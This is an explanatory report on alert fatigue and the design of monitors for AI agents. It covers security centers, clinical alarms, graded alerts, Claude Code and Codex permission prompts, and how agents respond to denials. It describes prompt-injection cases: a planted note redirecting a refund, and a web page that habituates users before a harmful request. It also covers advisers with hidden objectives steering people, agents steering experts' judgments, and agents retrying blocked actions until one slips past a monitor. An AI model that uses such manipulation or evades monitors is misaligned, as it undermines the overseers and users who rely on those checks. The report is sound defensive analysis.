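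When many alarms are false, security staff can become less likely to act on them and also reluctant to let software act by itself. In 2013, attackers stole customers' card details from the American retailer Target. A new tool detected the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where staff took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had disabled that feature. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, many security centers avoid automated responses because a wrong one could disrupt the business.

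Some analysts at firms that monitor other companies' networks said they pass on too many alarms because missing one could make them look incompetent or lead to a fine. The client then has to sort through the extra alarms. A developer who is blamed for a monitor's misses but not for its interruptions has the same incentive to let it raise too many alarms.

Five of the seven centers were in Britain, the researchers found participants through existing contacts, and people's accounts of their own work can be unreliable. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested analysts' judgment directly in a field study, using real alarms from the workplace of 12 security center employees. The employees judged 83% of the cases correctly but could rarely give a correct justification. Unless analysts record a sound reason for dismissing an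 alarm, neither a colleague nor software can safely apply the decision to the next one.

### Grouping, ranking and suppressing alerts

A security center can reduce its analysts' load without changing its detectors. It can group related alerts into one case, rank alerts so that analysts read the most suspicious first, or hide some alerts entirely.

Grouping and ranking work together in risk-based alerting, which scores an alert partly by what else has happened on the same computer. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each be too common to investigate, but all three on one machine in one day could mean that malware is stealing data. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, carried out what they describe as the first systematic evaluation of the method. They scored alerts on five features:

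- the severity level that the rule's author assigned;
- how many alerts occurred close together on the same machine or account;
- how many *different* rules those alerts came from;
- how rare that type of alert was;
- whether the alerts came at irregular intervals, since automated routine tasks tend to run on a schedule.

Across eight sets of alerts, the combined score had an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone and 0.87 for the best single feature. A queue might hold 15,000 false alerts, about as many alerts as one tool produced in a week at a company in the study. On average, a true alert in that queue would have about 7,500 false ones ahead of it in random order, 4,200 if ranked by severity and 1,200 if ranked by the combined score. Reading 1,200 alerts is still a lot of work, but an attack often sets off several alerts and an analyst needs to reach only one of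 them.

The method needs no training data and little computing power, but its results varied between datasets, and most of the data came from test networks with simulated attacks. If an attacker set off a single common alert on an otherwise quiet machine, that alert would score low on most of these features. Analysts might then never read it, because Uetz and colleagues have them read down the ranking until they run out of time.

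Suppression makes that outcome certain. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on automated screening, lists blanket suppression rules and skimming by severity among the ways analysts cope with a stream of poor alerts. It warns that both create blind spots that skilled attackers can exploit.

One of Alahmadi's interviewees, an analyst, gave an example of why suppressing alarms is tempting but dangerous. A client sells a piece of furniture that the analyst believed to be a fold-down "drop table". "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers try to slip into web forms, so every sale sets off an attack alarm. Turning the rule off would make the team miss real attacks on the shop's database. A narrow exception for the product's name in the order form would remove most of the false alarms while leaving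 the rule active elsewhere.

Teams can check a suppression rule by reading a random sample of the alerts it hides. When real attacks are rare, the sample may need to include thousands of alerts, as it may when teams sample the actions a monitor allows.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

The most direct evidence on agents comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who approved or refused an agent's commands as it worked in a test environment. They knew that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command had no effect.

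Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of commands that one caught and the other missed, from which the full comparison follows:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

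The testers would have added little as a second check. They refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. Adding their refusals to the classifier's blocks would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently also harder for people to recognize, so a developer can't assume that a person will catch what a monitor misses.

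Testers' refusal rate also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% for dangerous commands that came early to about 5% for those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people and don't show how any one person changed. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were those who had clicked through fastest, they might have been less likely to refuse a dangerous command from the start.

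Even if fatigue explains the whole decline, it doesn't explain why about 83% approved a clearly dangerous command early on. Some testers may have brought the habit of approving from their ordinary work. Others may have cared less because the files weren't theirs, in which case people would do better on their own projects. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also can't separate the effect of the number of prompts from the effect of their low predictive value. Before the planted command, the testers had presumably seen only routine requests, and fifty harmless prompts in a row are good evidence that the next one will be harmless too.

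Anthropic was testing its own product, and it doesn't report how often the classifier wrongly blocked commands in this experiment, even though a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic had earlier measured a false positive rate of 0.4% on its employees' traffic, which suggests that auto mode is far from blocking everything, but that figure came from different commands and an earlier version. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that the classifier is better than constant approval prompts but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run.

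Records of ordinary use also suggest careless approval, but they are harder to interpret. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, which alone doesn't show carelessness. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who refused every harmful action and nothing else would approve 99.9%. The planted commands are much stronger evidence because the right answer was known.

Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, so they still examine some of its requests. Plans come up less often than commands and describe the work in terms the user can judge. But users can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so plans probably deserve rejection more often than commands do. The gap between the 3% and 39% rejection rates therefore overstates the difference in attention.

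Many users have turned off some or all of the permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. These rules are a form of blanket suppression. A user who allows all Python scripts to avoid repeated prompts won't be asked about one that deletes their files. While auto mode is on, it ignores the broadest of these rules, so the commands they cover still go to the classifier.

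### What carries over to agent monitors

In all three settings, people face many requests, few of which matter, so some people turn them off. A heart monitor sounds because it has detected something abnormal, and about 11% of the arrhythmia alarms in San Francisco were true. Claude Code's manual prompts, however, appear because a command belongs to a category that needs approval, whether or not anything looks wrong, so their predictive value is close to the base rate. Anthropic's experiment therefore doesn't show how people would respond if they were asked to review only the few actions that a monitor flagged as suspicious.

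Inattention also has different effects in hospitals and in agent approvals. When a nurse ignores an alarm, the patient waits, and the hospital can measure the delay. An agent that asks for permission stops working until the user answers, so the easiest way to clear the prompt is to approve it, and the logs don't show whether the user considered the request carefully.

Attackers are a danger to security centers and agent users, but usually not to hospital patients. Someone who controls a web page that an agent reads might trigger a series of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, so that the user gets used to approving them before the harmful one arrives. Software that learns to hide whatever the user keeps approving would make this attack easier. It is safer for software to reuse a user's earlier answer only for the same command on the same target.

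Before raising an alarm, an agent monitor can gather more evidence, for example by listing the branches that a command would delete, much as a hospital monitor can check other ECG leads for a heartbeat. If the new evidence is reliable, this can remove a false alarm without making the monitor less sensitive. Hospital alarms can also wait a few seconds to see whether the problem passes, but that has no exact equivalent for agents, because a deletion doesn't become safer with time.

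Grouping applies more directly to agent approvals. Before deleting fourteen branches, an agent can send one request that lists them all instead of fourteen separate requests. But the user may approve the whole list at a glance and miss a branch with unmerged work.

A company can check whether its reviewers still read agents' approval requests by planting harmless imitations of dangerous ones, as Anthropic did. If reviewers refuse about 14% of the imitations, planting 200 would measure that rate to within about five percentage points. Regular tests might also make reviewers more attentive, because more of the requests they see would deserve a refusal. The measured rate would then be higher than the rate for a team that doesn't run such tests.

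## How people respond to different forms of verdict

How people respond to an alert also depends on what it contains. Suppose a monitor estimates a 30% chance that deleting some branches will destroy a colleague's work. It could show the user a red warning, an amber light on a scale from green to red, the figure "30%", the words "possibly harmful" or a sentence about which branches hold unmerged work. It could also rate how bad the loss would be. Much of the research on these forms comes from aviation, process control, medicine and weather forecasting. Faults are much more frequent in the laboratory experiments than they would be when monitoring agents.

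### Graded alarms

*Likelihood Alarm Displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988) tested an alarm with several levels, each showing how likely it was that something needed attention. Participants did a tracking task while judging whether four numbers on a display came from a signal or from noise. When the tracking was difficult, they judged the numbers better with the graded alarm than with a binary one, and their tracking was no worse.

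Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested whether alarm systems with more levels help people more. In a simulated chemical plant, 44 students calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. After each alert, the students had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, with no other information about it. They lost 2 points for each needless repair or missed fault and earned 1.5 for each correct order.

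Each student used one of three alarm systems. All three were equally accurate and raised 68 alerts per 100 containers, but they divided those alerts differently. After a practice round, the researchers told the students how often each kind of alert was true.

| System | Alert | Number of alerts | Share true | Alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three-stage | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
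| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four-stage | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Nobody could tell true alerts from false ones of the same color, so these figures give the expected number of mistakes. The binary system would lead to about 22 needless repairs and 13 missed faults, the three-stage system to 10 and 12, and the four-stage system to 9 and 9. As expected, students made fewer wrong decisions with each added stage, mainly because they made fewer needless repairs. The number of missed faults did not differ significantly, but with about 15 students per group, a small drop could easily have gone undetected.

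The fourth stage helped even though it added nothing that a perfect decision-maker could use. Both kinds of mistake lost the same number of points, so the best policy was to repair a container only if it was more likely than not to be faulty. With either graded system, following that policy means responding to red alerts and ignoring yellow ones, which leads to about 17 mistakes. Amber alerts are about as likely to be true as false, so either response works about equally well. Students made about 22 mistakes with three stages and 18 with four, probably because it is easier to ignore an alert that is true 18% of the time than one that is true 29% of the time. With the binary system, they made 35 mistakes but would have made 29 if they had ignored every alarm.

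Ignoring yellow alerts was therefore right in this experiment. Ignoring such alerts from a monitor of AI agents would be wrong if a missed harm were 10 times as bad as a false block, because 18% would then be about twice the threshold for blocking. Developers can't assume that users will take a low-level warning more seriously when the stakes are higher.

In an earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey, people answered about 70% of binary alarms. With a graded system, they answered 99% of the high-level alarms and 31% of the low-level warnings. On these figures, grading cut the share of false alerts that people answered from 70% to about 34%, but it also cut the share of true alerts they answered from 70% to about 64%. People still ignored alerts under the graded system, but mostly the low-level ones, which were more often false.

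Wiczorek and colleagues also suggest that people given four stages may have treated them as two, acting on red and amber and ignoring yellow and green. If so, a binary alarm with a higher threshold should work just as well. A later experiment tested this with 60 students in the same simulated plant. The higher threshold improved the combined accuracy of person and alarm, as the four-stage system did. People using it also missed the fewest faults, although the alarm itself missed more than the other systems did. They presumably answered more of its alerts because 69% of them were true. So if a person can only act or not act and has no other information, choosing a better threshold may help more than adding levels.

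*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) found no clear benefit from giving pilots a three-level alert instead of a binary one. In each of two experiments, 12 student pilots did a tracking task resembling flight control while watching for conflicts, meaning aircraft that might come too close. The three-level alert added a middle level for cases that were hard to judge. It did not improve the speed or accuracy of the pilots' responses overall. In the first experiment, it increased tracking errors by about 7%. In the second, it made pilots less accurate at detecting conflicts when tracking was difficult.

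One possible reason is that top-level alerts were only about as reliable as binary ones. By the published counts, 81% of top-level alerts and 78% of binary alerts were true in the first experiment, compared with 71% and 72% in the second. In the chemical plant, by contrast, red alerts were true 88% of the time in the graded systems and 43% in the binary one. The pilots could also check the traffic display themselves, so a middle-level alert that was right about half the time gave them one more thing to look at. Before adding levels, developers can compare how often graded and binary alerts are true in their own monitors.

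### Severity tiers for drug warnings

Levels can also indicate how bad an outcome would be. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centers whose software used the same list of dangerous drug combinations. One center sorted its alerts into three tiers. For the most severe combinations, the doctor could not prescribe both drugs. For the middle tier, the doctor could override the warning by giving a reason. The mildest alerts appeared without interrupting the doctor. The other center interrupted doctors in the same way for every alert.

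Doctors at the center with tiers complied with all of the most severe alerts, while doctors at the other center complied with only 34% of the equivalent alerts. Doctors at the center with tiers couldn't override the most severe alerts, so their full compliance doesn't show that they paid more attention. The middle tier is better evidence about attention because doctors at both centers could override those alerts. They complied with 29% of them at the center with tiers and 10% at the other.

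Doctors may have taken the middle-tier warnings more seriously because the mildest alerts no longer interrupted them. But the study compared two institutions without assigning doctors to them at random, so differences in staff or patients may explain part of the gap. Some overrides are also justified, so complying with a warning is not always the correct decision.

### Numbers and words

People can make good use of a probability when it is accurate and the consequences of each choice are clear. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), Joslyn and LeClerc had people play the manager of a road maintenance company. Each simulated night, they decided whether to pay to salt the roads or risk a larger penalty if ice formed. Everyone received a temperature forecast. Some also received a measure of its uncertainty, such as the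 probability of freezing, and others received advice on whether to salt, which works much like a binary verdict.

People with uncertainty information made better decisions overall. They salted roads more often when it was worthwhile and less often when it wasn't, and they trusted the forecast more. When the forecasts became less accurate, people who received only a temperature grew reluctant to act, but uncertainty information reduced this effect. One likely reason is that a mild night makes a forecast of frost look wrong, but not a forecast of a 30% chance of frost. A monitor that reports a 30% chance of harm might likewise lose less trust when an action turns out to be harmless, as long as its probabilities are accurate.

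Words are quicker to read, but people disagree about what they mean. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's estimates office, describes an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951, his office reported a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Kent took this to mean odds of about 65/35 in favor of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their odds ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

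Readers also tend to interpret probability words as closer to 50% than the writers intended. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports this tendency across countries and languages. The study tested people in 24 countries on the phrases used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assigns a numerical range to each one. Printing the range next to the phrase brought people's interpretations closer to the official definitions.

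A word can be too broad for a monitor of rare harms even if everyone understands it in the same way. The IPCC defines "unlikely" as a probability of up to 33%. Suppose a missed harm loses ten hours and a question takes 15 minutes. A monitor should then allow an action with a 1% chance of harm and ask about one with a 10% chance, but both are "unlikely" under the IPCC definition. A label with a range, such as "elevated, 5% to 15%", would separate them without implying more precision than the labeled data can support.

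### Showing an AI system's confidence

People find an AI system's confidence harder to use than a weather forecast when they also have their own opinions about a case. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had people use an AI model's help to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on details such as education and occupation. They report that showing the model's confidence made people follow it more often when its confidence was high and less often when it was low, but did not make the final decisions more accurate.

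People benefit from seeing a model's uncertainty only if they are right in some cases where the model is wrong. If the person and the model tend to misjudge the same cases, a low confidence score leads the person to rely on their own judgment, which is no better. As with escalation, showing a monitor's uncertainty therefore helps most when the user has information that the monitor lacks.

Displayed confidence can also affect how sure people are of their own judgment. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that people's self-confidence moved toward the confidence the AI displayed, and that the effect persisted after the AI was gone. Telling people immediately whether each answer was right reduced the effect. Reviewers of agent actions rarely get such feedback, because for most refused actions nobody finds out whether they would have caused harm. If a monitor always reports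 99% confidence, its reviewers may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

People make worse decisions with an AI whose confidence is miscalibrated. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Li and colleagues found that people relied too much on an overconfident AI and too little on an underconfident one, and had trouble noticing the miscalibration. When the researchers helped them recognize it, people misused the AI less but also began to reject good advice. A warning such as "these scores may be inaccurate" is therefore a poor substitute for correcting the scores. If nobody has checked a monitor's calibration, using its scores only to order the review queue is safer than showing a reviewer "97%".

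### Rationales and borrowed arguments

A rationale can give a reviewer information that a score can't, but people may also trust it because it reads well. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from language models with explanations. People overestimated how often the models were right, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to express the model's confidence, people were better at judging whether the answers were right.

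An October 2026 trial at Anthropic shows how far an agent's arguments can shape the decisions of trained professionals. For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) recruited 50 analysts who specialize in estimating cause and effect. Each worked with Claude Code to evaluate an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it.

The analysis required four decisions with no single right answer. As Turner (2026) describes in *AI advice and expert judgment*, the analysts had to choose:

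- whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost;
- which of two statistical methods to use for comparing farms;
- whether to cover all member farms or only those enrolled in the program;
- whether to count every farm equally or weight farms by production.

For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The agent was instructed to argue honestly for that option, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly supported the other option. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

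Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time across the four analytical decisions. But a coin flip decided which option the agent favored, so someone who ignored the agent would still match it half the time by chance. A better measure of the agent's influence is that analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favored it than when it favored the alternative.

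The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller (17 points) and not statistically significant. But the earlier decisions shaped the result. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Their accounts of the analysis therefore gave little sign of the agent's influence, although most recalled their decisions accurately.

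The order in which the agent and the analyst gave their views may have mattered. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

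A monitor's rationale could have a similar effect because it also gives the reviewer reasons for one answer, often before they have formed an opinion. If the monitor approves a deletion because "the user asked for a cleanup", the reviewer may approve it too and write the same reason in the log. Someone who reads the log later will see two judgments that agree, although the second may just repeat the first. A written justification from the reviewer is therefore weak evidence of an independent check.

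However, the trial did not test monitors. Both options were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent did not make a mistake, whereas a reviewer who approves a harmful action does. The agent also worked with each analyst for about an hour and had instructions to take a side, while a monitor's rationale may be one or two sentences about a command. The data was synthetic, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject. Most importantly, no group received the agent's choice without its arguments, so the trial can't show how much the arguments added. A developer could test this for a monitor by showing reviewers the same planted actions with a bare verdict, a list of checked facts or an argument, and comparing how many harmful actions they refuse in each case.

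The agent's one-sidedness came partly from its instructions, but agents can be one-sided without such instructions. KIberblick describes a comparison in which an agent with no assigned preferences chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could give the best argument for each option or ask for the expert's view first. In the branch example, a monitor could give an argument for each option by stating that eleven of the fourteen branches are already merged and that the user may have meant only local ones.

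People can also find advice helpful when it leads them to a worse choice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions. Two of the three advisers had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, and they raised the odds that people would prefer one roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial cases, 86.8% of people called one of these advisers helpful and 78.9% the other, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Asking reviewers whether they like a monitor's explanations therefore won't show whether the explanations improve their decisions.

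### The argument that oversight wears down the overseer

A clearer verdict helps only if the reviewer can still judge it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents, as currently designed, gradually weaken this ability. They start from an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, but the operator still has to take over in the rare and difficult cases.

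Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents. A user has to pursue their own task while checking the agent's plans, tool calls and results, which arrive faster than anyone can read them. The user then falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Because the agent does most of the work, the user also gets less practice at the skills needed to notice a mistake. Over time, the user becomes less attentive and less able to judge the work.

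When training agents, developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve confident summaries and fluent rationales without checking them, training on those approvals could teach the agent to write more summaries and rationales of that kind. The same could happen to a monitor if its developer rewards rationales that reviewers accept. Acceptance is a safe measure of quality only when the developer knows the right answer, as with planted commands.

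The first steps have more support than the last. Decades of research on automation have shown that operators lose track of systems they only supervise. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 20 professionals who used an agent for a data-science assessment. People who handed more work to the agent got further but produced invalid solutions more often, while experts more often gave up some progress to examine the agent's output. The study covered a single assessment, so it can't show whether anyone's skills declined. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite for such a decline comes from other uses of AI or from users' own accounts, and they present the training loop as a possibility rather than an observation.

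Mitchell and colleagues also answer two objections that bear on the form of a verdict. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as they happen. This shows that the task is harder, but not that people can't learn it. The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but point out that explanations can be wrong, can anchor the reader's judgment and require the same critical thinking that the user is losing.

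Their remedies include changing what a reviewer sees and when. In "pre-commitment", the reviewer records a decision before seeing the system's recommendation. For the branch deletion, the screen would first show the command, the user's request and the list of branches, and reveal the monitor's score and reasons only after the reviewer had chosen. If the reviewer and the monitor disagreed, the case would get a second look. This takes longer, so it suits a few serious cases a day better than hundreds of routine ones. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

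Other remedies don't depend on the reviewer's judgment at the time. A company can enforce breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks and make sure that the person who approves an action doesn't benefit from the approval. It can also track whether reviewers spend less time on each case while approving just as many, or whether they stop asking for more evidence when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tracking is workplace surveillance and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer could leave each request open for a minute before approving it.

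### Tying levels to fixed responses

One objection to graded verdicts is that they don't remove the binary decision. An action either runs or doesn't, so a monitor that reports "30%" only passes the decision to someone who may be tired and may never have thought about where the threshold should be. The experiments partly support this. People seem to reduce four alarm levels to two, they disagree about what "likely" means, and seeing an AI model's confidence didn't make their decisions more accurate. The objection is largely right if a person has to interpret every score.

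But a company can decide in advance what happens at each score level, so a person doesn't have to interpret every score. With the costs in the Mozilla example, software would allow an action with less than a 12.5% chance of harm, ask a person about anything between 12.5% and 75%, and block the rest. People would still choose the thresholds, but they could weigh the costs once, in advance, instead of under pressure each time.

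Fixed responses can also help reviewers find the harmful actions among many alerts. In the earlier example, a company's monitor raises 109 alerts a day, 9 of them true, and the 20 highest-scoring alerts include 6 of the true ones. If reviewers open alerts at each level about as often as those alerts prove true, they will open 6 of the top 20 and 3 of the other 89, and find about 2 harmful actions. If the software holds the top 20 actions until someone opens their alerts, reviewers will see all 6 harmful ones. But they will have to open 20 alerts instead of 9, and may still approve some actions without reading carefully.

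Enforcing drug warnings can increase compliance, but it can also endanger patients. Doctors complied with every alert in the top tier because the software enforced it. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomized trial of software that almost completely blocked doctors from combining the blood thinner warfarin with a particular antibiotic. Doctors responded as intended to 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it.

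Strictly enforcing a wrong verdict can cause harm, whereas even a tired reviewer may sometimes overrule it. A fixed block therefore needs either strong evidence that the level is reliable or a quick way to appeal to someone with authority to lift it. A fixed hold can meet a lower standard, since a wrong hold only delays the action until somebody answers.

A person still reviews the middle group, and the form of the verdict matters most there. A reviewer who sees only "30%" has to work out what to do, but one who is asked a specific question, such as whether to delete only the eleven merged branches, can answer it from the list in front of them.

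## How agents respond to a monitor's verdict

The agent reads the monitor's verdict, usually before any person does. After a block, it may give up, retry the same command, look for another way to get the same result, or find a safer way to do the task. The message that comes with the block affects its choice.

### What the agent receives after a denial

When Claude Code's classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the denial in place of the command's output. The denial includes a reason, often just the name of the matched rule, and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. The agent then writes a new call, which may go through the same check. After three denials in a row or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and brings in the user. If the agent is running from a script with no user to ask, the software ends the process.

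When the reviewer in Codex denies an action, the agent receives the reviewer's rationale and an instruction not to work around the denial. Codex ends the turn (the agent's work on the current request) after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

A Codex user can approve a denied action by picking it from a list of recent denials. According to OpenAI, the approval covers only one retry of that exact action. The retry still goes to the reviewer, which sees the user's approval but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Limiting each approval to a single action guards against a mistake made by Claude Code's classifier, which treated one approval as standing permission for similar actions.

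Trębacz and colleagues report that, inside OpenAI, Codex continues after a denial and finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. An agent can also find an acceptable alternative after a needless denial, so this result doesn't show that the denials were correct.

Stopping rules are necessary because every retry gives the monitor another chance to make a mistake. Anthropic's monitor missed 17% of real overeager actions. If a monitor missed harmful actions at that rate and its errors were independent, an agent that tried three harmful actions would get at least one through 43% of the time, and an agent that tried ten would do so 84% of the time. Errors on similar actions are probably correlated, which would lower these figures, but unlimited retries would still make an agent much harder to stop.

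### What false blocks cost

A low false-positive rate still produces false blocks in long sessions. If a monitor wrongly blocks a share *f* of harmless actions and its errors are independent, then over *n* reviewed actions

Pr(at least one false block) = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

At Anthropic's published false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 500 reviewed actions has two false blocks on average and an 87% chance of at least one. If every block ended the session, only 13% of such sessions would finish. If the agent can recover, a false block may require no more than one retry.

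If the monitor's errors were independent, they would trigger the limit of three blocks in a row in about 1 in 30,000 sessions of 500 actions. But an agent that keeps retrying the same command makes the errors dependent. If the monitor blocks each retry of a wrongly blocked command 70% of the time, about half of all false blocks will be followed by two more, which stops the agent. The limit therefore works well only if the agent changes its approach after the first block.

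A very long session will probably reach the limit of twenty per session even if the agent does nothing wrong, because a false-positive rate of 0.4% produces an average of twenty false blocks in 5,000 reviewed actions. Codex's limit of ten in the last 50 avoids this problem because it depends on the recent rate of denials, not the session's length.

If a developer makes denials easier for an agent to recover from, the monitor can also block actions at a lower probability of harm. Suppose a stopped agent waits 30 minutes for its user, a retry takes one minute and a missed harm loses ten hours of work. If every false block stops the agent, blocking is worthwhile when the probability of harm is at least 4.8%. If the agent recovers by itself half of the time, a false block loses 15.5 minutes on average, and the threshold falls to 2.5%.

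### Denials with and without reasons

Few experiments seem to have kept the monitor the same and changed only its message to the agent, but at least three have.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that checks each tool call against fixed rules written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters handled 278 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. In one condition, an agent whose call was denied learned only that the call had not run. In the other, it also learned which rule the call had failed and received a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange.

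| | Bare denial | Denial with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions later carried out properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

When denials included reasons, agents made fewer blocked calls and more often met the missing requirement before trying again. They also completed more tasks than with bare denials, but that increase could be due to chance. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without a monitor, and the rate was about four percentage points lower with bare denials and about two points lower with reasons. The largest model did worse when denials included reasons, but it never received a denial in most of the tasks that account for the difference, so the message can't have caused the worse results in those tasks.

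These recovery rates are far below the "more than half" that OpenAI reports for Codex, partly because Sankar and colleagues counted only cases where the agent eventually carried out the denied action properly, while OpenAI counted any acceptable solution. Many of the denied actions, such as canceling a non-refundable ticket, also had no proper version. And the Qwen models are much smaller than the model behind Codex.

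*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) compared three messages on 70 tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent would read. In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to refund Bob, but a note in the transaction history tells it to pay Eve instead. The monitor blocks the payment to Eve and warns the agent that the user never named this recipient. The agent can then pay Bob.

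| Message after a denial | Tasks completed | Tasks completed, among runs with a denial | Runs with a second denial, among runs with a denial | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason or next step | 60% | 50% | 56% | 0% |
| "Tool call denied" | 53% | 33% | 70% | 0% |
| No message | 50% | 35% | 77% | 3% |

The pattern matches the first experiment, but the samples are small. The second row's recovery rate, for instance, comes from about 40 runs, and chance could explain the gap between 50% and 33%.

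The third experiment separates the effect of the block from the effect of its explanation. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model predict the consequences of an agent's next action. If the predicted consequences were bad enough, the software blocked the action and returned an explanation so that the agent could revise its plan. The researchers then replaced the explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders, but kept the judgment of whether the action was risky.

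One experiment removed the explanation from the monitor's feedback, along with the numerical risk score, the relevant policy and any suggested action. With a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model as the agent, the safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6 out of 100, while the task-completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. In this setting, the agent stayed safe without those details but needed at least some of them to complete its tasks as well as before. Because the experiment removed them all together, it can't show which mattered most.

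Zhao and colleagues also reversed the risk judgments, labeling safe predictions as risky and risky ones as safe. The safety score rose to 90.1, but task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, so developers comparing denial messages have to measure task completion as well as safety.

None of the three experiments tested whether an agent does better when a denial states a calibrated probability or a severity level.

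### Warnings, requests and safer versions

A monitor can also send the agent a message without blocking anything. Claude Code has a separate check that scans web pages, files and command output for instructions that might hijack the agent. If something looks suspicious, the agent still receives the content, along with a warning to distrust it and return to what the user asked for. When a subagent (a second agent that does part of the task) finishes, a classifier reviews what it did. If the classifier finds a problem, the main agent receives the results with a security warning. Both designs preserve useful content when the warning is wrong, but they depend on the agent to respond sensibly.

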